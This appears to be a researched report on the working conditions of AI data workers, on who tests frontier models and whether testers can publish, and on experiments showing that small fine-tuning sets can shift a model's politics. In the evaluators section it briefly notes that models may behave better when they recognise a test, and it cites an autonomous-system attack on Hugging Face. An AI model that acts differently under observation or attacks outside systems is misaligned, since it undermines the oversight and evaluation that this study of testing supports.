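Independent contractors had a higher median wage, about $20.50, but 56 per cent of them trained without pay, compared with 10 per cent of full-time employees. They also lack legal rights that employees have, including the minimum wage and overtime.

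Suppliers had suspended 31 per cent of the respondents at some point, nearly always without pay. One former worker for Outlier lost access for three months, until a manager stepped in. The worker had appealed and received what looked like an automated reply. Only 14 per cent of respondents thought the standards they had to meet were completely clear.

Raters often had little room to use their own judgement, and they had no part in making the decisions described here. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's models for GlobalLogic, said his instructions were to ask Google's Gemini when he didn't know something, instead of researching it. In late 2024, Google stopped encouraging raters to skip material outside their expertise and told them to rate the parts they understood.

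*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) found much lower pay. Most of its questions had about 600 to 700 respondents. On average, workers spent 12.3 hours a week on online platforms and earned $58.76 a month, two fifths of the Egyptian minimum wage. Their hourly rate of $1.22 was slightly above the national average, so the low monthly total partly reflects short hours. But three quarters relied on the money to pay their bills, and nearly half had earned less than $30 in the previous month.

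The Egyptian workers gained little leverage from their education. Sixty per cent had a bachelor of science or a technical degree, but some believed they would get more work by hiding their qualifications, and one wondered whether to stop mentioning an engineering degree. Another worker recalled that people who complained together about a pay cut "took a ban".

Most respondents had used Microsoft's UHRS, which recruits and pays its workers through intermediaries such as Clickworker. One respondent's earnings stayed at Clickworker for 39 days before reaching PayPal. In WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, Antonio Casilli, a co-author of the Egyptian study, describes a longer chain, in which an American company subcontracts recruitment to a Chinese platform, which subcontracts it to a Japanese one. Workers at the end of such a chain may not know which company set their pay rate.

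### What volunteers can and cannot show

People with a grievance are more likely to answer a union's survey, and this can distort the results a great deal. Suppose suspended workers were five times as likely as others to respond to CWA. A true suspension rate of 8 per cent would then produce a figure close to the 31 per cent that CWA found:

(0.08 × 5) ÷ (0.08 × 5 + 0.92) ≈ 0.30

Surveying ten times as many people in the same way would not correct this bias. The bias could also run in the other direction, because workers who have lost their accounts lose touch with the networks that share such surveys, and those who fear breaking a confidentiality agreement may stay silent. The sample also draws disproportionately on suppliers that employ raters, so it is better evidence about those suppliers than about the lawyers who do data work for Mercor.

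WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European survey in which a team led by the researcher Ter Hoeven posted a short questionnaire as a task on several platforms, and more than 5,000 people completed it. This method reaches people who have never thought of joining a union, but it misses anyone whose account a platform has closed. Many of these respondents were also highly educated, and many were migrants or were caring for relatives, which limits the other jobs they can take. Three surveys in different places all found well-qualified people doing this work, so that finding is more reliable than any of the surveys' percentages.

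A volunteer's account can be good evidence that something happened, but not of how often it happens. The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project started by the Distributed AI Research Institute, relies on such accounts. Data workers investigate their own workplaces and present their findings and political demands as essays, podcasts or comics. Tech Policy Press traces the idea to 1880, when Karl Marx drew up 100 questions for workers about their jobs.

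According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, workers in the project described outsourcing firms that sought out refugees and people living in Kenyan slums. In Germany, some migrants had contracts tied to their residence permits. Employers know that a worker who might have to leave the country if she quit has very poor alternatives to the job.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) also involved workers directly, and five of its authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union. Insiders know which questions to ask and whom to approach. But they also have a stake in the answers, so their work is more convincing about how a practice works than about how common it is.

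Fairwork, a research project that last rated online work platforms in 2025, scores companies on five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. These scores depend less than survey results do on which workers volunteer. But they measure whether a company meets minimum standards, which may reveal little about what a typical worker earns or how much say she has.

### Professionals who train models

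Specialists can earn much more than raters. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports rates of $100 an hour or more, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives examples of $150 and above. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) says some experts get hundreds of dollars an hour. These rates are at the high end of the range, since Mercor's payroll averages about $133 per contractor per day.

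For *You Could Be Next*, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers along the supply chain. He mentions a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Another worker, Katya, wrote checklists without learning whose model they would train. Mercor paused her first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. A later project was nearly identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to find questions that the model got wrong.

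Longreads also features Fowler, a screenwriter. Four platforms hired her for seven projects between February and April 2026 and dismissed her from all seven. She describes work vanishing from her screen while she was typing out criteria. Mercor told her that it tries to give people "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

AI laboratories are partly responsible for how irregular this work is. According to Dzieza, a laboratory might find that its model is weak at chemistry, order training material from chemists, and then pause the project to see whether the first batch helped. Next it may want only organic chemists, or it may change supplier. Suppliers get little warning, so they keep more contractors available than they need and promise them nothing. Idle contractors cost them almost nothing, because contractors earn money only when they have tasks. The chemists therefore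 can't be sure of earning next month's rent.

Professionals also work under close supervision. Mercor's monitoring software tracked one television producer's time to the second and could deduct any minutes it classified as unproductive. He began switching it off and reading instructions unpaid because he feared losing the job if he seemed slow. A retail expert's target for a single task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She also turned the software off, and she asked chatbots for help.

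Suppliers forbid data workers from using AI tools to do their work, because laboratories are paying for human knowledge. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors had lost their jobs for doing so. The ban protects the quality of the data, but tight deadlines give workers a reason to break it.

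### Does higher pay bring more control?

The interviews and surveys suggest that professionals gain some influence over the content of their work and little else:

| | Low-paid raters | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pay | About $15 an hour in the US, $1.22 in Egypt | Often $100 an hour or more for scarce skills, much less for general work |
| Unpaid time | Waiting, tests and some training | Waiting, and overruns that workers hide |
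| How work ends | Suspension or dismissal, often unexplained | Cancelled projects and removal without warning |
| Knowledge of the client | Many know they are working for Google or Microsoft | Often none |
| Influence on instructions | Apply somebody else's guide | Write criteria for single questions |
| Rights in the output | None reported | None reported |

Reviewers can overrule even the experts who write the criteria. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told CWA that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their answers down. Managers suggested doing more tasks to raise the average score, which was easier for the managers than handling an appeal. A biologist with a doctorate said the supplier had recruited specialists but, except for one task, gave them the same work and pay as everyone else.

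Professionals also have no more security than raters, and in some respects they know less about their work. Many raters in the CWA survey could name Google as the company they served. At Mercor, managers use codenames, and one agreement allowed contractors to say only that they had provided expertise in their field "to improve models for a top AI lab". Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that laboratories benefit from this secrecy because workers can't charge more for experience they can't prove. A lawyer who has written hundreds of excellent checklists may look much like a beginner to the next supplier.

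Neither Dzieza nor CWA describes a worker who kept any rights in her material or earned more when a client reused it. This matters more for professionals, because a client can use a good checklist to train a model many times, while the expert who wrote it receives an hourly fee regardless of what it is later worth.

The playwright earning $10,000 a month may have some bargaining power if the theatre pays him less, but such an advantage can disappear quickly. A linguist had steady checklist work for a year, until the models could answer almost every question he set. He had since been out of work for five months.

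### What organising has won

Low-paid raters have won gains that the professionals still lack. In 2023, workers who rate Google's search results got their first pay rise, with support from the Alphabet Workers Union. Some went from $10 to $14 an hour immediately and were promised $15 by the end of the year. The extra $4 an hour comes to about $6,000 a year for someone working 29 hours a week.

In 2024, contractors who work on Google Help for the outsourcing company Accenture went further and negotiated a collective agreement. It guaranteed remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay, and banned software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements. Fowler had no such notice, and the television producer had no such protection from monitoring. These gains fit the theory that collective bargaining helps most when workers can easily replace each other, but they remain exceptional.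 Raters at GlobalLogic are still campaigning for standard pay, paid leave and job security, and say that the company has retaliated against them for speaking out.

Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that workers in Germany have set up works councils at TikTok and at two outsourcing companies, Majorel and Telus. German law requires an employer to consult its works council before dismissing anyone and to get the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. These rights address two of the most common complaints in the American interviews. But works councils represent employees, so they do little for freelancers, and they generally leave wage negotiations to trade unions.

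Dachwitz also mentions the founding of Kenya's Data Labelers Association and the first strikes by content moderators in Spain. He credits neither with a pay rise or a collective agreement. By his account, the Kenyan workers have so far gained an organisation of their own, which has some value in an industry where confidentiality clauses keep workers from comparing their experiences. The Spanish strikes show that moderators will stop work together, but a strike gives them power only if the employer can't easily send the work elsewhere.

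The newest organisation, Data Workers United, began with an online meeting of more than a hundred people in late November 2026. Participants asked for more visibility and recognition. Milagros Miceli of the Distributed AI Research Institute, one of the two organisations behind Data Workers United, added pay and protection to those requests. Over the next two years, Data Workers United plans to build a network, offer training, support workers in labour disputes and hold a global congress in autumn 2027.

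It is too new to have won anything. Unlike a trade union, it is funded by a philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife Pam. That lets it start without collecting fees from people earning $1.22 an hour. But it may have to close if the donor stops funding it, and a network of supporters cannot by itself call a strike at a supplier or sign a contract with one.

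### Which legal rights apply now

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work. The *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) covers online and in-person work, whatever the worker's employment status, and takes account of chains of subcontractors. Amanda Brown, who represented workers in the negotiations, said the treaty covers people who label AI training data, according to People Matters.

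The treaty defines a platform as a business that organises or facilitates paid work using automated decision-making systems. Mercor, which interviews applicants with an AI model and monitors contractors with software, would probably qualify. A traditional outsourcing company could argue that it falls outside the definition because human managers run its projects. Governments may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers after consulting employers and unions, though they must report their reasons to the ILO.

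Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists rights that the treaty gives both employees and freelancers, including freedom of association, collective bargaining, protection from discrimination and a safe workplace. Collective bargaining could matter most to data workers, because in the United States antitrust law can stop freelancers from agreeing on a price. The treaty is weaker on pay and social protection. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that the treaty doesn't settle disputes over these or over who counts as an employee, and leaves much of this to national law.

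None of these rights is in force yet. The treaty takes effect 12 months after two countries have ratified it, according to The Express Tribune's *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at ILO* (2026), so it cannot bind any country before June 2027, and then only those that ratify it. The vote was 406 to 8, but the United States voted against it, according to the law firm Littler. Germany, the United Kingdom and India abstained, according to RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes the solidarity economy. Many of the people who train frontier models live in these four countries, where ratification looks less likely than elsewhere.

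The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the directive requires the law to presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons. The platform must also provide a private channel for workers to contact each other.

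These rules would have changed several episodes described in the interviews. When Mercor moved thousands of people to the $16 project, it deleted most of their chat channels and switched off direct messages between them. On Surge AI's platform, people often learn they have lost their jobs only when they find their task list empty one morning. The directive would make both practices hard to defend.

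A directive normally gives a worker rights against a private company only through national law, so data workers in countries that missed the December deadline must still rely on older rules. The directive applies only to work done inside the EU, so it does not cover an annotator in Nairobi or Cairo whose ratings go to a European client.

American data workers have no equivalent, and their best hope is probably the courts. Mercor's rate of $16 an hour was below the minimum wage in California and several other states, which is illegal if the workers are employees but not if they are genuine contractors. *You Could Be Next* reports that three class actions filed within six months accused Mercor of controlling its workers too closely to classify them as contractors. Workers had brought similar cases against Surge AI and Scale AI, and Scale was settling.

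If the workers win, Mercor could owe them the minimum wage and overtime, but it could also recruit elsewhere. A city can regulate Uber because the drivers have to be there to work, whereas a supplier of training data can hire in another state or country the same week. Kirn Gill, who rates search results for Telus in Missouri at $14 an hour, told CWA he expected the company to let him go when the state's minimum wage rose to $15.

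## Observation of who tests models, who pays and who may publish

Many of the raters in the union's survey test models as well as train them. But they see only a few replies, must keep their ratings confidential and rarely find out whether anybody acted on them. They lack what a tester needs to have power over a laboratory: access to the model, freedom to report the results, and consequences for the laboratory when the model fails.

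A tester who has full access but cannot publish must rely on the laboratory to take her advice. If she can publish but has seen only the finished product, she may miss faults that arose during training. In either case, the laboratory can ignore her if a bad result has no consequences for it. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, similarly expects outside evaluation to achieve little if testers lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a laboratory's decisions.

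Test results can have consequences that aren't legal, such as a laboratory losing customers after a poor public ranking. Who pays for the tests also matters, because a sponsor can usually stop paying.

### Votes at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula converts the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent. A model that scores 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their contests. The site opened in 2023 as an academic project, and its ranking soon became the one that the industry and the press watched most closely.

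*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million contests on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the highest-scoring version can raise a company's score even if none of the versions is better than the others. Suppose all 27 are equally good, and chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. A true lead of 20 points would mean winning only about 53 per cent of contests, but 20 points may move a model up several places when many models have similar scores. Votes cast after the release gradually correct a lucky score if the company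 releases the same version that it ranked, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that it will. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was a special version, tuned for conversation, that the public could not download.

The large companies also got far more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. A company can learn what voters like from users' questions and votes. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

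The operators had also stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and listed only 47 as retired. Of those 205, 64 per cent were open-weight or fully open-source. Removing models makes the scores less reliable, because the formula compares two models partly through the opponents they have in common.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that voters rarely saw one of Cohere's models. They therefore had a motive to find unfairness, but the counts of private versions and missing models don't depend on that motive.

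The operators disputed much of the study. They said that they had described private testing in a public policy in 2024, and that a provider wasn't treated unfairly just because another chose to submit more models. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for models the public couldn't try. They also disputed which models count as open. The study estimated that fully open-source models received 8.9 per cent of the data, but the share rises to 38.6 per cent when open-weight models are included. The operators did agree to revise how they choose which models voters see.

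The biggest change since then is who pays. The operators set up a company in 2025, raised $100 million from investors and began selling evaluations to model developers, so some of the companies they rank are now their customers. Doubts about the method have also persisted. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user, rather than how well a model does long and consequential work.

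An individual voter has almost no influence on a laboratory. The ranking's operators have more, because they decide how often each model appears and which scores stay private. But few people would be interested in a ranking without the leading models, so the operators also need the largest laboratories to keep taking part. The privileges that Singh and colleagues found are consistent with a bargain between the operators and these laboratories.

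### Benchmarks and their sponsors

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring them. Its maker can usually test a released model without the laboratory's permission, by paying for access like any other customer. The maker also needs money to write the tasks.

OpenAI paid for 300 of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of difficult original mathematics problems built by Epoch AI. OpenAI owned those 300 problems and could see the solutions to most of them. Epoch AI disclosed the funding in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent. Earlier models had scored about 2 per cent. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding sooner, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have insisted on telling them.

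OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and no evidence emerged that it had done so. But when Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent, lower than OpenAI had reported. The gap doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI may have tested a stronger version, allowed it more computing time or used a different selection of problems. Epoch AI's result is more useful to customers because it describes a model they could buy. Epoch AI could publish it because OpenAI owned the questions but did not control the scores.

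Mercor has a different conflict of interest, because it sells training data and tests to laboratories and also studies which tests are missing. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* divides American work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks, using the Department of Labor's catalogue. An AI model matched the questions in 29 benchmarks to those tasks. Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five questions match it. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5 per cent, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task.

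Five of seven legal occupations have some benchmark coverage, compared with 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. The benchmarks test lawyers' tasks heavily but hardly test those of legal secretaries and court clerks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 per cent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

This makes the market for new benchmarks look very large, and Mercor says it hopes to help fill the gaps. Some of its choices make the gaps look wider. It left out benchmarks that the best models have already mastered and those that only ask for an answer or advice, and it capped the number for each group of occupations. It acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look too low, and that it can't tell by how much. The list also includes Mercor's own APEX benchmarks. The map is therefore good evidence that legal secretaries get less attention than lawyers,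 but the 90 per cent figure is probably too high.

Benchmark makers influence what laboratories work on, because a laboratory can train its models to do well on any test that customers follow. But benchmark makers cannot stop a laboratory from releasing a model that scores badly.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Testers who examine only the finished product miss some faults. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that the worst risks may arise while a laboratory is using a model internally, long before release. It cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model involved was still at an early stage of development, so a test just before release would have come too late. Testers can also miss faults because models can behave better when they recognise a test.

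Outside testers have been getting deeper access to AI models for some time. OpenAI has let them try early versions of its models since GPT-4. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit, access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". In October, however, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quoted two people familiar with the negotiations, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach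 competitors.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The terms for three of these arrangements are the best documented:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people; the first assessment took 11 weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
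| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Selected models, training records and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto over reports | Staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
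| What the company provides | Equipment, workspace and free use of models | Tools and computing power | Equipment, workspace and computing power |

METR's position looks the strongest. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions, though *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive findings. By contrast, the non-profit laboratory Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal would at least be embarrassing for OpenAI.

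OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also covers METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, setting its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help find faults during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

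Critics say none of this amounts to the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee worried about a model is unlikely to tell the team in confidence. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

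*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but a report published after the model has gone on sale can't influence the decision to release it. METR published its first assessment of Anthropic only a week after finishing the work.

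### Who pays the evaluators

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. This gives them one less reason to go easy on the companies they examine, but they still need those companies' permission to do the work.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting company, to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year.

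A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the things evaluators need and said they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. A consultant who owns no shares still has a reason to be lenient if he hopes for next year's contract. Accenture has many other clients, so losing Anthropic would not ruin it, but an evaluation team built mainly for Anthropic would be hard to use elsewhere. This is the hold-up problem again, except that here the evaluator has made the specialised investment.

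The laboratories also choose their evaluators. If METR became too demanding, Anthropic could rely more on Accenture or on SecureBio, which it also uses. Reuters reported that the parties had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets but leave each evaluator with fewer other laboratories to work for. METR's best bargaining tool is probably its reputation, because Anthropic would have to explain to the public why it had stopped working with METR.

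### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first assessment under these terms, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and studied internal records on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

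METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that material had been redacted and describe it in general terms.

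Redactions were hardly a problem in the earlier exercise with four companies, since METR reported no important ones beyond those it noted in the text. The difference may be due to the subject. Competitors would like to know how an AI company speeds up its research, and readers need the same information to judge whether the acceleration is dangerous. A company can therefore have an honest commercial reason to remove the most important evidence. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, which makes its independence more important.

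METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The evaluators agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's report did not give enough evidence for it. They thought a staff survey was too small to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". They expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

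METR made a potentially more serious criticism in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July. METR could not enforce that threshold. Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed it and what to do next.

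OpenAI's assessors have less access but a better way to get their findings acted on. Transluce's full, unredacted findings will go to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redaction to that committee, but it cannot make the committee act. METR's findings could also prompt Anthropic's directors to act, but no single body at Anthropic has a written power to stop a release on safety grounds.

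### Licensing without a licence

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Duque (2026), in *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*, its two main parts required federal agencies to strengthen their own computer security and the government to set up a voluntary process through which developers of the most capable models could give officials access to a model up to 30 days before its release.

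The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the order could not lawfully have created one because it invoked no statute allowing it, and predicted that the courts would block any attempt to impose a permit system without such a statute.

Ten days later the Commerce Department achieved a similar result by applying export controls, the rules on which technology may go to foreigners, to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, probably because such rules can apply to foreign citizens inside the United States and it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The models were unavailable for 19 days, until 1 July.

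On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would release GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but it complied. This is good evidence of the government's power, since the company did something it openly disliked. The government didn't have to ban the model, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

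Lawfare's October article concludes that this is licensing in practice, because a voluntary request works like a legal requirement when companies expect to lose their product if they refuse. A commentator who had predicted this when Trump signed the order pointed to both cases as confirmation in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation. The argument has support across the political spectrum. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes it from the left.

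The word "licensing" makes the system sound more transparent than it is, because the public can't tell what a model has to do to pass. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the approach a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, complained that the government had not hired the experts it needed for such decisions.

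Two cases in one month are not many, and a company willing to sue might show that the government's legal position is weak. But a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than 19 days, and Anthropic got its models back without winning one. The American government can therefore impose consequences, the strongest of the three conditions, even though it has published little about what its testers look for or find.

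### British testers and European law

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and taxpayers pay for its many specialist testers. It often tests leading models before release and publishes some of its results. But no law requires laboratories to give it access or act on its findings, so it relies on agreements with them. These agreements can still lead to changes. In 2025 the institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI made repairs in response to some of them, though it had its own reasons to want those repairs. If a laboratory didn't want to make a change, the institute could only try to persuade the company, or ministers and the public.

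The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers over developers of general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. The Office can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Because it must protect trade secrets when it reports, it may have some of the same difficulties as METR in explaining its conclusions.

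A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a laboratory with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Stopping all sales for 19 days would cost the same laboratory about $2.6 billion, so the power to withdraw a model may worry it more than the fine. But the AI Office has to follow a procedure set out in law, hear the developer's case and give reasons that a court can review. Developers can release a model without its approval, so a dangerous one could be on sale for some time before the office finished its work.

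## Controlled experiments on whether trainers can shift models and opinions

The European Union's AI Office can withdraw a dangerous model, but a regulator might have no grounds to act against a model with a slight political slant. Researchers have tested in experiments whether trainers can create such a slant and whether it changes what people believe. There is much stronger evidence that trainers can change a model than that the model can sway an electorate.

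### Whose judgement a model learns

In 2022 OpenAI described how about 40 contractors had helped train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, by writing sample answers and ranking the model's replies. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion but had not learned from the contractors. It was less clear whose judgement the model had learned, because the contractors agreed with each other on only about 73 per cent of comparisons and followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers.

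A year later Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models about 1,500 questions from American opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained on human feedback tended to answer more like liberal, well-educated and wealthy Americans than other models did. The difference could have come from the raters, the companies' instructions or the training text. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) narrowed down the cause by comparing three families of open models before and after post-training. Their partisan lean came mainly from post-training rather than from the text used in earlier training.

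To isolate the raters' influence, researchers have to vary the raters and keep everything else the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated answers from the same pool, mostly about gender, for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them about 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then trained seven small open models separately on each group's ratings.

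The group differences carried over into the models but were smaller. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points.

The researchers' choice of how to handle disagreement among raters mattered more than the raters' gender. Raters disagreed about 85 per cent of the answers. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points, while training on the majority's verdict cut it by 15.8. The 8.4-point gap is more than twice the effect of replacing all the men with women. Keeping only the answers on which everybody agreed cut toxicity by 3.9 points, though this also threw away most of the data.

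The experiments used small models, and another AI model scored most of their answers, so the exact figures may not apply to Claude or ChatGPT. But the results fit what data workers say about their jobs. A rater's politics can influence a model, and whoever decides how to combine the ratings can strengthen or weaken that influence without consulting the rater.

### Two hundred answers about economics

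Trainers can move a model much further by writing its sample answers. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 questions about economics and had an AI model answer each from a free-market, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were dry and defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and all passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a finished model, on each set of answers.

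The resulting models' political positions also shifted on subjects not covered in training, such as criminal justice and the environment. On these subjects, the free-market model moved about 19 points to the right on a 100-point scale, and the left-leaning model moved about 17 points to the left. Their scores on a mathematics test stayed within one point of the original model's, so a developer checking only for lost ability would not have noticed the political shift.

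Ordinary business material had a similar effect. Fifty answers to human resources questions, written in the style of a consultant who stresses structural causes of workplace problems, moved the model about 15 points to the left. A company could therefore give its chatbot a political slant by accident. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) also says that two to three dozen examples can shift a model's politics.

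AI judges gave most of these scores, but judges from four providers agreed closely. On an outside test based on opinion surveys, the models moved only slightly in the expected directions. Gemma-3, a smaller open model from Google, moved 4 points to the right and 9 to the left.

An important limitation is that these researchers controlled all of the final training. When they mixed in an equal amount of neutral material, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift, and the free-market model remained clearly shifted on only 2 of 10 subjects. The experiment shows what a staff member could do by choosing the last few hundred examples, if nobody tested the model's politics afterwards. It doesn't show the effect of a much smaller share, such as 200 slanted answers that a data worker slipped into a set of 200,000.

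### Principles drafted by the public

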